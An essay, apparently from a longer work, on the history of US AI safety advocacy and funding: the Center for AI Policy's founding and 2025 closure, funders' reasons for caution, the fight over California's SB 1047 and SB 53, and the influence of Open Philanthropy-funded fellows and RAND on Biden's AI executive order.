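Tristan Williams, who worked on the Center's policy team, tried to measure the same funding imbalance in his account of the Center's closure. His main estimate is that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. He based this on a quick look through published grants rather than a full calculation. The grants suggested that under 2% went to the kind of direct advocacy that advocacy nonprofits do. He expected the true share to be higher, because some funders do not publish political grants and individual donors rarely publish anything. He was 90% confident that it was between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the funding landscape gave him a best guess of 2.5%.

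He estimated total AI safety spending at $400 million to $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million, which implies $20 million for advocacy. Combining the ends of his ranges gives $4 million to $300 million. The $20 million figure is at least plausible. The Center cost about $160,000 a year per employee, and at that rate Green-Lowe's 56 advocates would cost $9 million before advertising or outside lobbyists.

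The 3% figure overstates how much donors favoured policy research over advocacy, because it is a share of all AI safety money, including technical research, which is expensive and which few people on any side want to cut. In Green-Lowe's count, which covers only governance, advocates are more than a fifth of the staff.

Green-Lowe thinks funders favoured research because they had been researchers themselves. He looked up the staff of five grantmakers: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder of AI safety work in 2023. To count as an expert in political advocacy, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government that included trying to persuade people. One person clearly qualified. Green-Lowe counted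 five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with incidental experience as 15% of an expert each.

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

On the other side, he counted fifteen people with mainly academic-style backgrounds. He also counted the borderline cases and three people from the incidental group as one half each.

15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

The ratio is 3.8 researchers per advocacy expert, which Williams rounds to four. It depends heavily on how the five borderline cases are counted, some of which were jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. The ratio falls to 2.2 if all five count as full experts and not as researchers, and rises to 8.6 if they count only as researchers.

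A search of five major funders found only one clear expert in political advocacy. Green-Lowe says that Open Philanthropy hired a specialist only in April 2025, two years after AI regulation became front-page news. Grantmakers did consult outsiders in Washington, but he says that many of these were junior and that funders did not have to explain why they had ignored their advice. His evidence can't show whether former researchers chose to fund research because they understood it, or whether funders decided on research first and then hired people who could judge it.

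In his last post, he also complains about how the funders judged applications. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored applications against published criteria, such as up to eight points for providing as many homes as promised. The AI safety funders sent him brief refusals without scores. He never learned how many edited bills or congressional meetings they expected for the roughly $2 million they might have spent on the Center. One grantmaker told him that published targets would encourage advocates to hold many useless meetings, which is a fair worry, although scoring the quality of meetings might ease it. But research applicants went through the same informal process. Vague criteria can explain why a grantmaker's tastes mattered so much, but they don't show whether those tastes were wrong about advocacy.

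### The Center for AI Policy as a test case

The Center came closest to testing what Green-Lowe recommends. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Its founding announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, names Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants, a fund that made quick decisions, and from private donors. The announcement already described the group as "funding constrained" and advertised for a policy analyst and a communications director.

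The Center made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. Larsen had left by spring 2024. Green-Lowe says Larsen, his co-founder, had found political change harder than expected, doubted that the Center could become powerful enough before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and forecasting to the daily work of the office.

In April 2024 the Center published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would have required licences for the most advanced AI systems. A revision a year later relied more on private auditors, in the hope of appealing to Republicans. It combined several measures:

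- Developers of frontier systems would have to commission audits, and a small federal office could block a release if the audit was inadequate.
- The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and know their customers, and wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- Groups of people who suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue for compensation.
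- The government could act at once if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

The Center did not ask for a pause in AI development. When its staff raised a pause or a ban, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but when they raised mandatory audits, they were invited back.

The Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, or about four a week. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe says these edits would have made changes such as strengthening a safety office's powers or protecting its officials' financial independence. He does not name the offices, because doing so would break Washington etiquette. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very few bills of any kind. The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills and two candidates for Congress. One of the candidates, Representative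 Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security promises, in language that echoed the Center's candidate questionnaire.

That is a respectable amount of activity for a staff that averaged about six. It is much less clear whether it changed anything. Even Williams, who wanted the Center to survive, writes that its staff do not really know. The edits are the best evidence of influence, but outsiders cannot check them. Green-Lowe never expected a quick victory. The plan was for the Center to become familiar and trusted, so that Congress would have a worked-out bill and people to call after some future disaster. The Center closed before any such disaster could test the plan.

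The Center had raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom, and Green-Lowe estimated that it took 80 hours to find a new employee but only one hour to raise the money to fund them. He hired as fast as he could, and the Center reached ten staff in January 2025. Then its funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. He had asked at least eight funders for help, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, without success, and by the summer the Center had stopped operating.

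Green-Lowe believes that funders read too much into Larsen's departure. When Williams began writing his account, he blamed funders' general dislike of advocacy, but conversations with people who knew the funding world persuaded him that the Center's own mistakes mattered more. In his view, it hired too quickly, had people in the wrong jobs, and lacked technical expertise and a clear direction. Disagreements over strategy also contributed to two founding members leaving early. He adds that nobody he spoke to thought the Center had done more harm than good.

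In its 2025 letter turning the Center down, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas and its success in educating policymakers, but doubted the staff's political skill. It considered their lobbying record better than it had first believed, but still too weak for the high standard it applied to advocacy nonprofits. It also mentioned tax and donors' sensitivities. Green-Lowe objects that the letter contains no benchmarks. Still, its criticisms are similar to those Williams collected from other people, so it is harder to attribute the refusal to prejudice against politics.

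Some funders did support advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supported the Center, the youth-led group Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide that drew on Williams's account, notes that Open Philanthropy's large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, covered both its charity and its lobbying arm. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, an independent donor ranked the Center among his top five choices. The Center's staff were therefore not alone in thinking it deserved money.

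Another reply came from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who said that right-of-centre policy work was short of good opportunities rather than money. The Center's experience of hiring in 2024 fits that, but Open Philanthropy's own letter describes several advocacy nonprofits doing good work in 2025 with too few donors to support them all. Both accounts could be true, since conservative groups were only one part of the field and the accounts may describe different years.

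### From 2025 back to 2023

Almost all of this evidence dates from 2025, but the gap it is meant to explain was widest in the spring of 2023. Nobody seems to have counted researchers and advocates at that time. The imbalance was very probably worse than in 2025, since two of the three safety groups that lobbied in 2023 did not yet exist that spring. In that respect, Green-Lowe's case may be stronger than his ratio suggests.

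Williams's evidence about funders' refusals is less useful for 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund turned the Center down in March 2024, and most other funders did so in 2025. The Center did not exist in early 2023, so the criticism for that period has to be that funders did nothing to help create such an organisation. Williams gives some support for this when he counts more than ten fellowships that train people for AI safety research and none that leads directly into advocacy. An advocacy fellowship takes years to produce experienced people, so funders would have had to start one well before ChatGPT was released.

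According to the CeSIA essay, a 2022 post on LessWrong urged more people to leave technical research and work on buying time. Most readers replied that outreach backfires when done badly, and that it would be done badly. Green-Lowe responds that a few hours of training prevents most blunders, and that any serious bill meets opposition. The essay shares Green-Lowe's side of the argument and calls for a large shift towards advocacy now, but it concedes that the verdict of 2022 "was probably reasonable on the evidence of the time". This suggests that funders may have been wrong without being careless.

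The low cost of an advocacy office is a better argument than the ratio for the view that funders made a mistake. The Center's whole annual budget in 2025 was $1.6 million, about 0.2% of Williams's best guess at annual AI safety spending. A donor who saw even a modest chance that Congress would turn to AI could have paid for a small office with a draft bill ready and still funded nearly all the same research. It is doubtful that money alone would have produced a good office, though, because the Center had so much trouble finding suitable people even when donors were generous.

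The Future of Life Institute further complicates the case for blaming funders. The donor who ranked the Center so highly in 2024 judged that the institute did not need more funding. The institute did not have to persuade a grantmaker that lobbying was worthwhile, yet it spent very little on it.

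## The view that caution was right

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote around the end of 2020, about two years before the pause letter, explained why the organisation was reluctant to campaign for AI laws. He began with a success from another field. In 1991, two foundations paid for a study of what might happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke up. The president of one foundation arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with the senators' aides. The programme that followed eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

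Nobody in that account hired a lobbyist, but Carter could specify the legislation he wanted Congress to pass, which Muehlhauser could not do for AI. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster progress might bring growth that eases political conflict, or it might leave too little time to build safeguards.

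### Doubt about the sign

Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty". A funder facing it is unsure whether a policy's effect would be positive or negative, and how large it would be. He gave an example to show why this matters so much. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing.

0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

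A second grant has the same chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing equally large harm.

(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is worth only half as much as the first. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the grant would be worth nothing, however large the possible benefit. A funder that requires at least one unit for every $40,000 would make the first grant and refuse the second.

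The arithmetic also helps to explain why such a funder would favour research. If a study could reveal in advance whether the second grant would do harm, the funder would cancel the grant in the harmful case, and the expected value would return to 40. The study would be worth up to 20 units, as much as the campaign itself. But that assumes the opportunity is still there when the study is finished. If the delay halves the benefit, waiting yields 0.4 × 50 = 20 units, no more than funding the grant without the study. Much of the disagreement between the cautious and the impatient is about how fast the opportunity was shrinking.

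Open Philanthropy was unsure whether some policies would help or harm, but it was still willing to fund advocacy for goals it had come to favour, although it admitted that it had no concrete list of them. Uncertainty about a policy is also a weaker argument against employing lobbyists, because they can switch bills when the evidence changes. It was a good reason not to campaign for a licensing law in 2021, but a weaker reason to have almost nobody in Washington who could campaign for one in 2023. However, an office with no agreed agenda has its own problems, as the Center for AI Policy's first months showed.

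### Twelve tentative policies

On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that "much has changed" and listed twelve measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk. They included licences to develop the most advanced models, independent testing, tracking of advanced chips, clearer liability for developers and a power cutoff for large computing clusters. He said these were his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's, and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board but owned no shares in the company.

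He wrote that none of the ideas on the list had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them could turn out to do more harm than good. To his knowledge, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail to put into effect. Readers with skills, contacts or money to offer could fill in a short form. So in the weeks when Congress was becoming interested, a leading grantmaker on the subject had a list of topics but no bill.

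One footnote shows that his caution was sincere. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for making chips and funding for AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring dangerous AI sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind again. Congress had passed large chip subsidies in 2022, so anyone who had lobbied for them on his earlier advice would have helped to enact a policy he soon leaned against.

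Green-Lowe thinks the tentativeness lasted longer than was justified. He argues that by 2025, anyone still unsure about safety rules should have to name a specific drawback that might outweigh the benefit. He estimates that a strict regime like the one the Center proposed would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He compares this with the value of the lives it might save, using a deliberately low figure of $1 million per life, which makes a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths worth $1 trillion.

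The sum is correct, but cautious funders worried less about compliance costs than about a badly chosen law making catastrophe more likely, in which case the trillion dollars would count against the law. Green-Lowe addresses some of the ways this could happen. He doubts that companies would move abroad, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called such threats "just theater". He doubts that rules would leave the market to a few giants, because a developer that can spend $1 billion on computing can afford a $1 million audit. He considers it very unlikely that modest rules would lead to nationalisation, given how badly President Truman's attempt to seize the steel mills went in 1952. These answers are persuasive for audits and whistleblower protection, but less so for licences, which give officials much more power to shut newcomers out.

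Amodei later gave the cautious side some support. In June 2026 he recalled that AI's radical effects had not yet arrived and that nobody knew exactly what form they would take. He thought this made the right policies hard to design, even if there had been the will to act. He runs a company that those policies would have regulated.

### Laws that outlast their purpose

A law based on a wrong forecast can stay in force for decades. In *Import AI 375*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) described policy as a ratchet, because governments rarely give up a power once they have it. He was looking back at the confident warnings he had helped OpenAI make about an early language model in 2019. He had come to prefer a couple of policy ideas that would be good in any future over a package built around one prediction.

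Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who has written more on this side of the question than anyone else, draws a similar argument from the first AI laws. His July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* follows the European Union's AI Act through two changes in the technology. The Act's drafters first aimed at particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models became dominant, they added rules based on how much computing a developer used to train a model. Companies then found that they could improve results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question, and regulators had to adjust again.

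Green-Lowe replies that a bill can include a way to update it. The Center's bill would have created an office to rewrite the technical thresholds as AI changed. He adds that an outdated law would still have protected people in the meantime, and he sees no reason to think that drafting will get easier if the technology keeps speeding up.

The two men agree more here than they seem to. Leicht supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection and outside testing, which make sense however the technology develops. He doubts their political appeal, because an ambitious politician has little to champion when advocates warn of the biggest danger in history but ask only for modest measures. A programme built on these measures in 2023 would have carried little risk of locking in a bad law, but advocates might have struggled to find anyone in Congress to fight for it.

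### Credibility and early opponents

Officials may stop listening if the dangers they hear about fail to appear. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, says this happened with AI and biological weapons. Advocates used the example of engineered pathogens to make the risk vivid, and some decision-makers came to believe the danger was closer than it was. When later evidence suggested that current models gave limited help with making such weapons, the advocates lost credibility. He names no officials, so it's hard to tell how widespread the damage was. He also points out that safety rules create paperwork immediately, while nobody sees the disasters they prevent.

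Green-Lowe argues that holding back also carried risks. If advocates had warned for years without proposing a bill, people would have asked whether they meant it, and if they had kept quiet, people would later have asked why they hid what they knew. He accepts that a truly offensive lobbyist can do harm, but thinks that staying calm, listening and being polite is enough to avoid it. Further skill, he argues, comes with practice. He writes that nobody becomes a good paediatrician by publishing articles, and that nervous beginners could start with uncontroversial bills or in state politics.

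That is a good answer to the fear of clumsy amateurs, but Leicht's story is about competent people. They hedged their claims, and the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Practice might help only a little with that. But a researcher who briefs an official runs the same risk as a lobbyist, so avoiding lobbyists gives little protection.

Another fear is that campaigning will mobilise opponents. After California's governor vetoed a major safety bill in 2024, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that the fight had brought industry, open-source developers and sceptical academics together, and that next time they would already know one another and have their arguments ready.

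Green-Lowe thinks delay could not have prevented this. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, most of whom would have had those jobs even if AI safety advocates had never existed. A bill takes months to get through Congress, so at least one of the 299 would notice it. He says a bill only seems to create opponents, because people don't see them until there is something to oppose. OpenAI's behaviour fits this account. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation was essential, but AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that he was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

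This explains why the first fight was unavoidable, but it does not answer Leicht's claim that losing the first fight makes the second one harder. However, Leicht's own reasoning also weakens the case for restraint in 2023. He wrote that the California bill was the easiest fight safety advocates would ever get, because their opponents were still getting organised. If so, a fight in the spring of 2023 would have been easier still, because Andreessen Horowitz was not yet a force in Washington. He has also written that politicians in 2023 knew how little they understood AI and welcomed expert help, which was no longer true by 2025.

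Leicht acknowledges that his advice to wait depends on AI growing dangerous gradually, with smaller accidents along the way that give advocates another chance. He concedes that anyone who believed 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

### Party politics

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, from February 2025, Leicht describes a movement with little support from either party. Republicans saw AI safety as one of Biden's regulations and wanted it gone. Democrats hardly defended it, even when Vice President JD Vance disowned AI safety at a summit in Paris. Experts no longer seemed neutral either, because an aide could look up which side they had taken in California. He thought that renaming the cause "AI security" would convince nobody unless its demands changed too.

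Green-Lowe agrees that the danger is real but thinks advocates can manage it. In his experience, about four hours of training per person is enough to stop well-meaning people from comparing AI to climate change or COVID-19 at work. He recommends hiring staff from both parties and endorsing only bills that have sponsors from both.

One reader of Green-Lowe's series objected that bad manners had not caused Republican opposition. The reader argued that Republicans had turned against the advocates solely because they had taken technocratic proposals to the administration in office, which had begun to carry them out. Green-Lowe largely accepted this. He answered that an executive order is never bipartisan, and he thought it had been careless to push for one that only one party supported. But he considered Republican opposition shallow, because the Republican aides he met in 2025 were not hostile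 to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position.

The exchange poses a problem for the cautious view, because safety advocates had almost no lobbyists in Congress in 2023 and the issue became partisan anyway, apparently because of work with the executive branch. Nobody made a large effort to court Republican members that year, so it is unclear whether doing so would have softened the reaction.

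### Quiet work and public campaigns

Muehlhauser later defended restraint on another ground, writing that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act, companies' own safety policies and the export controls on chips. Leicht regards the safety institutes as the best result of the period, because they built expertise in government without provoking much opposition.

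But lobbyists also do most of their work behind the scenes. Persuading a committee aide to change a clause is the kind of quiet work that Muehlhauser praises. At most, his point counts against relying on publicity, and he did not go even that far. In the same comment, he encouraged people who expected disaster to say so loudly and repeatedly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to action.

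Leicht's objection to public campaigning is much stronger. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he argues that a mass movement needs a constant demand, as the Brexit campaign had. Safety advocates keep having to change theirs. A movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. He expects that people with broader complaints about technology companies, jobs or the environment would take over such a movement, and that opponents would use its most extreme members to discredit the experts.

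Leicht also fears that paid organisers would spoil the public support that already exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks senators took the public anger seriously because it was plainly genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising populist conservatives, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the anger as manufactured. He prefers groups with a narrow constituency of their own, such as the youth-led organisation Encode.

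Green-Lowe, by contrast, thought that because movements grow slowly, advocates had to start building one without delay. In May 2025 he guessed that well-funded groups might need three years to build an effective movement, and that rules would start to change companies' behaviour only around 2030.

By mid-2026, safety advocates had money and political committees, and Leicht's complaint had changed. In *The Flood*, he worries that advocates are relying entirely on a single strategy. His example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law in exchange for overriding many other state AI laws (preemption). Prominent safety groups rejected the bill because of the preemption, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht understands the tactic but thinks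 it discourages other politicians from trying anything new.

He also argues that concentrated money attracts opposing money. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, safety and industry super PACs spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had made AI safety his cause, and Bores lost. But Fortune (2026) counted AI spending in 35 elections by late June and found no other race in which the two sides had opposed each other.

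Leicht recommends more political organisations, with different politics, and wants donors to start on them early. A new group needs time to earn a reputation in Washington, recruit senior people and test its messages, so one put together at the last moment will be fragile. This is nearly the same as Green-Lowe's case for founding a lobby before 2023.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

California provides the best available test of these arguments, because advocates there pushed a strong bill, lost, and tried again. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of its official sponsors, the term for outside groups that back a California bill. The fund's policy counsel appears in a California State Senate release on the bill. The legislature passed it in late August, when the fund was barely a year old. *A Heated California Debate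 Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that Congress had not passed anything similar.

SB 1047 faced strong opposition. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had warned of companies leaving the state and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says several other California Democrats in Congress joined her, and accuses them of repeating false claims about the bill. Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign, though supporters of the bill quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* suspected that other opponents had more political influence.

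Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Zvi quotes and disputes the message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Newsom promised to work on a replacement. Wiener told a reporter that if the failure led to real policy, it would be "a win in the long run" (*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, 2024).

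Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ training operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes, from 2026 | No |
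| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |

The veto led fairly directly to the new law. According to DiFeliciantonio (2025), the process relied heavily on recommendations from an expert panel the governor had set up. Anthropic formally supported the final version. Other large companies and venture capital firms lobbied successfully to remove outside audits and raise the revenue threshold, so that fewer developers would face the full requirements. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also credits the veto with making discussion calmer and more practical.

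Leicht's predictions after the veto were only moderately accurate. He expected opponents to return quickly and well organised, and they returned and won real concessions. He also expected the veto to discredit rules based on training computation, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In February 2025 he warned advocates against another fight like SB 1047 in California. They avoided a repeat by asking for less, which was partly his advice, but they went back to the legislature within months. The federal draft he liked in 2026 borrowed from the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53. If advocates had stayed away from state legislatures to save political capital, the federal drafters would have had less to copy.

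On balance, the lost fight seems to have helped the later law more than it hindered it. But a modest transparency bill might have passed in 2024, without a year's delay or an angry industry, if anyone had tried one first. Opposition also continued, with AI investors and executives launching the super PAC network Leading the Future in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the law.

### How far California resembles Congress

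The fight over California's SB 1047 is a poor guide to what lobbying Congress in 2023 would have done. Democrats controlled the state's legislature and governorship, and much of the fight was within the party. It therefore shows little about whether the same bill would have divided Democrats from Republicans in Washington, where Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate. Transformer's commentary called federal legislation a pipe dream for this reason.

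The outcome in Sacramento also depended on one man, Governor Gavin Newsom. KQED reported speculation that Newsom, who had presidential ambitions, did not want to make enemies among people profiting from AI. If he had signed SB 1047, it would now be the standard example of successful advocacy, even though the advocates and opponents would have been the same.

Failure also did little lasting harm in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and the governor could invite a new attempt as soon as he had rejected the old one. Congress passes far fewer laws and may leave a subject alone for years after a defeat. Advocates who lost there in 2023 might have waited much longer than twelve months for a second try, and Leicht's warnings about losing goodwill are strongest in that case. However, the opponents were also less prepared in 2023 than when SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk,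 and the California record doesn't show which difference would have mattered more.

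## The view that safety advocates were already influential

In October 2023 the news organisation Politico argued, in effect, that safety advocates already had considerable influence in Washington. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced Open Philanthropy's money to staff in Senate offices and federal agencies, and to research at think tanks that Congress consults on technology. Opponents of AI regulation have used the same account ever since, citing larger sums over time.

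### Fellows and think-tank grants

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays the salaries of people with technical knowledge while they work for a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 to fund the first group. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were in place. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's chief allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

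Some of these placements had less to do with AI than the list suggests. Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist with, according to his office, "limited involvement" in AI policy. The fellow at Senate Commerce worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person full-time.

Open Philanthropy also gave large grants to think tanks.

| Recipient | Grant | Year | Purpose |
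|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million | 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND Corporation | $10 million | 2023 | Biosecurity |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | 2019 | Launch of the centre |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further support |

Most of the money RAND received in 2023 was therefore for biosecurity, although it overlaps with AI safety where AI might help someone make a weapon. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then a technology adviser in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

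Some of this network was evidently built deliberately. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reports that he told an effective altruism forum in 2017 that even "fairly junior positions" in government could carry great influence.

### Objections from critics and replies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on speculative dangers would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. She also feared that licences for advanced AI would protect the few companies able to meet the conditions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, objected that much of the influence was hidden. He said Congress had so little time for technology that it might act only once.

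Other critics saw a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its own staff where they might write the laws governing it.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and would not affect smaller developers. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. RAND said no funder could influence its findings and that it could study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

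Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, choose the offices where fellows worked, or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. In an August 2022 document that slightly complicates the last claim, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that they need not hold any particular worldview.

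Critics who alleged a conflict of interest thought licensing would enrich Anthropic, but its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's Sam Altman did support it. The evidence for a shared worldview is much stronger than the evidence that the network was working for either company.

Horizon's independence is harder to establish. Zwetsloot said it now operated separately from Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That is 39% of the $30.1 million in recorded grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, so its original funder was still its largest. Horizon says it takes no corporate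 money, according to fundsforNGOs, a guide to grants.

### Access and pressure

The fellows and think tanks gave safety advocates access to decision-makers and the chance to help them with their work. Access is different from pressure, which is the ability to punish or reward politicians for their decisions.

| | Brief staff and draft text | Ask for a vote | Reward or punish the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
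| Fellow in Congress | Yes, for the office | Not on the sponsor's behalf | No |
| Think tank with charity status | Yes | Within the lobbying limits | No |
| Lobbyist for an advocacy nonprofit | Yes | Yes | Through the nonprofit's limited election work |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Yes, by spending on elections |

A fellow who drafts a good clause on AI testing has no recourse if the senator drops it, because the senator is the fellow's boss and the fellowship soon ends. A think tank can testify against the decision or publish a critical paper, but it cannot spend money on the senator's next race.

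Congressional rules are also supposed to stop sponsors from using fellows as lobbyists. Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and the House forbids work that benefits the sponsor directly or indirectly. It is debatable how far either rule applies to a philanthropic funder that has strong opinions but no product to sell.

Enforcement of the disclosure rules has been poor. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports that Senate fellows filed between April 2016 and July 2018, and found that about 14% left out the source of the income. Of the 26 Senate fellows the American Association for the Advancement of Science helped to place in 2017–18, only half filed both required forms. The House required no disclosure at all. Even a complete form may name only the immediate sponsor, so it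 could list Horizon but leave out Good Ventures. These gaps support the complaint about secrecy, which also applies to long-established fellowship programmes.

Think-tank staff sometimes came close to lobbying. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, which may or may not have been lobbying under tax law. He stressed that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

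### RAND and the executive order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of 30 October 2023 is the best evidence that access could produce policy. Section 4 directed NIST to develop safety standards and required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. These were central aims of people worried about catastrophic risk.

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding that he explain RAND's part in the order. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

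The match is striking, but Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed. The White House had probably been drafting for months by then, so he may have been recommending measures he knew were already in the text. The reported drafts are better evidence of RAND's influence than the testimony.

RAND describes a smaller role. It told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. Liberty Nation reported that an AI researcher interviewed by Politico thought RAND had crossed from technical assistance into an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. RAND staff helped in each account, and the accounts differ mainly over who had the idea first.

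RAND seems to have had a large influence on one important section of Biden's AI order, but the White House had other sources of advice too. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of Biden's AI strategy, had invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of his colleagues to the White House that spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. The order also contained more than 100 instructions to agencies, many on subjects far from catastrophic risk.

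None of this required a lobbyist, because US tax law does not treat work on an executive order as lobbying, and a president can sign one without a vote in Congress.

A president can also cancel an executive order without Congress. In April 2024, RAND's own researchers warned in a paper on AI and false information that Biden's order on AI "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the order among the real achievements of the "inside game" and treats its revocation as a sign of how fragile those achievements were.

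### What survived the revocation

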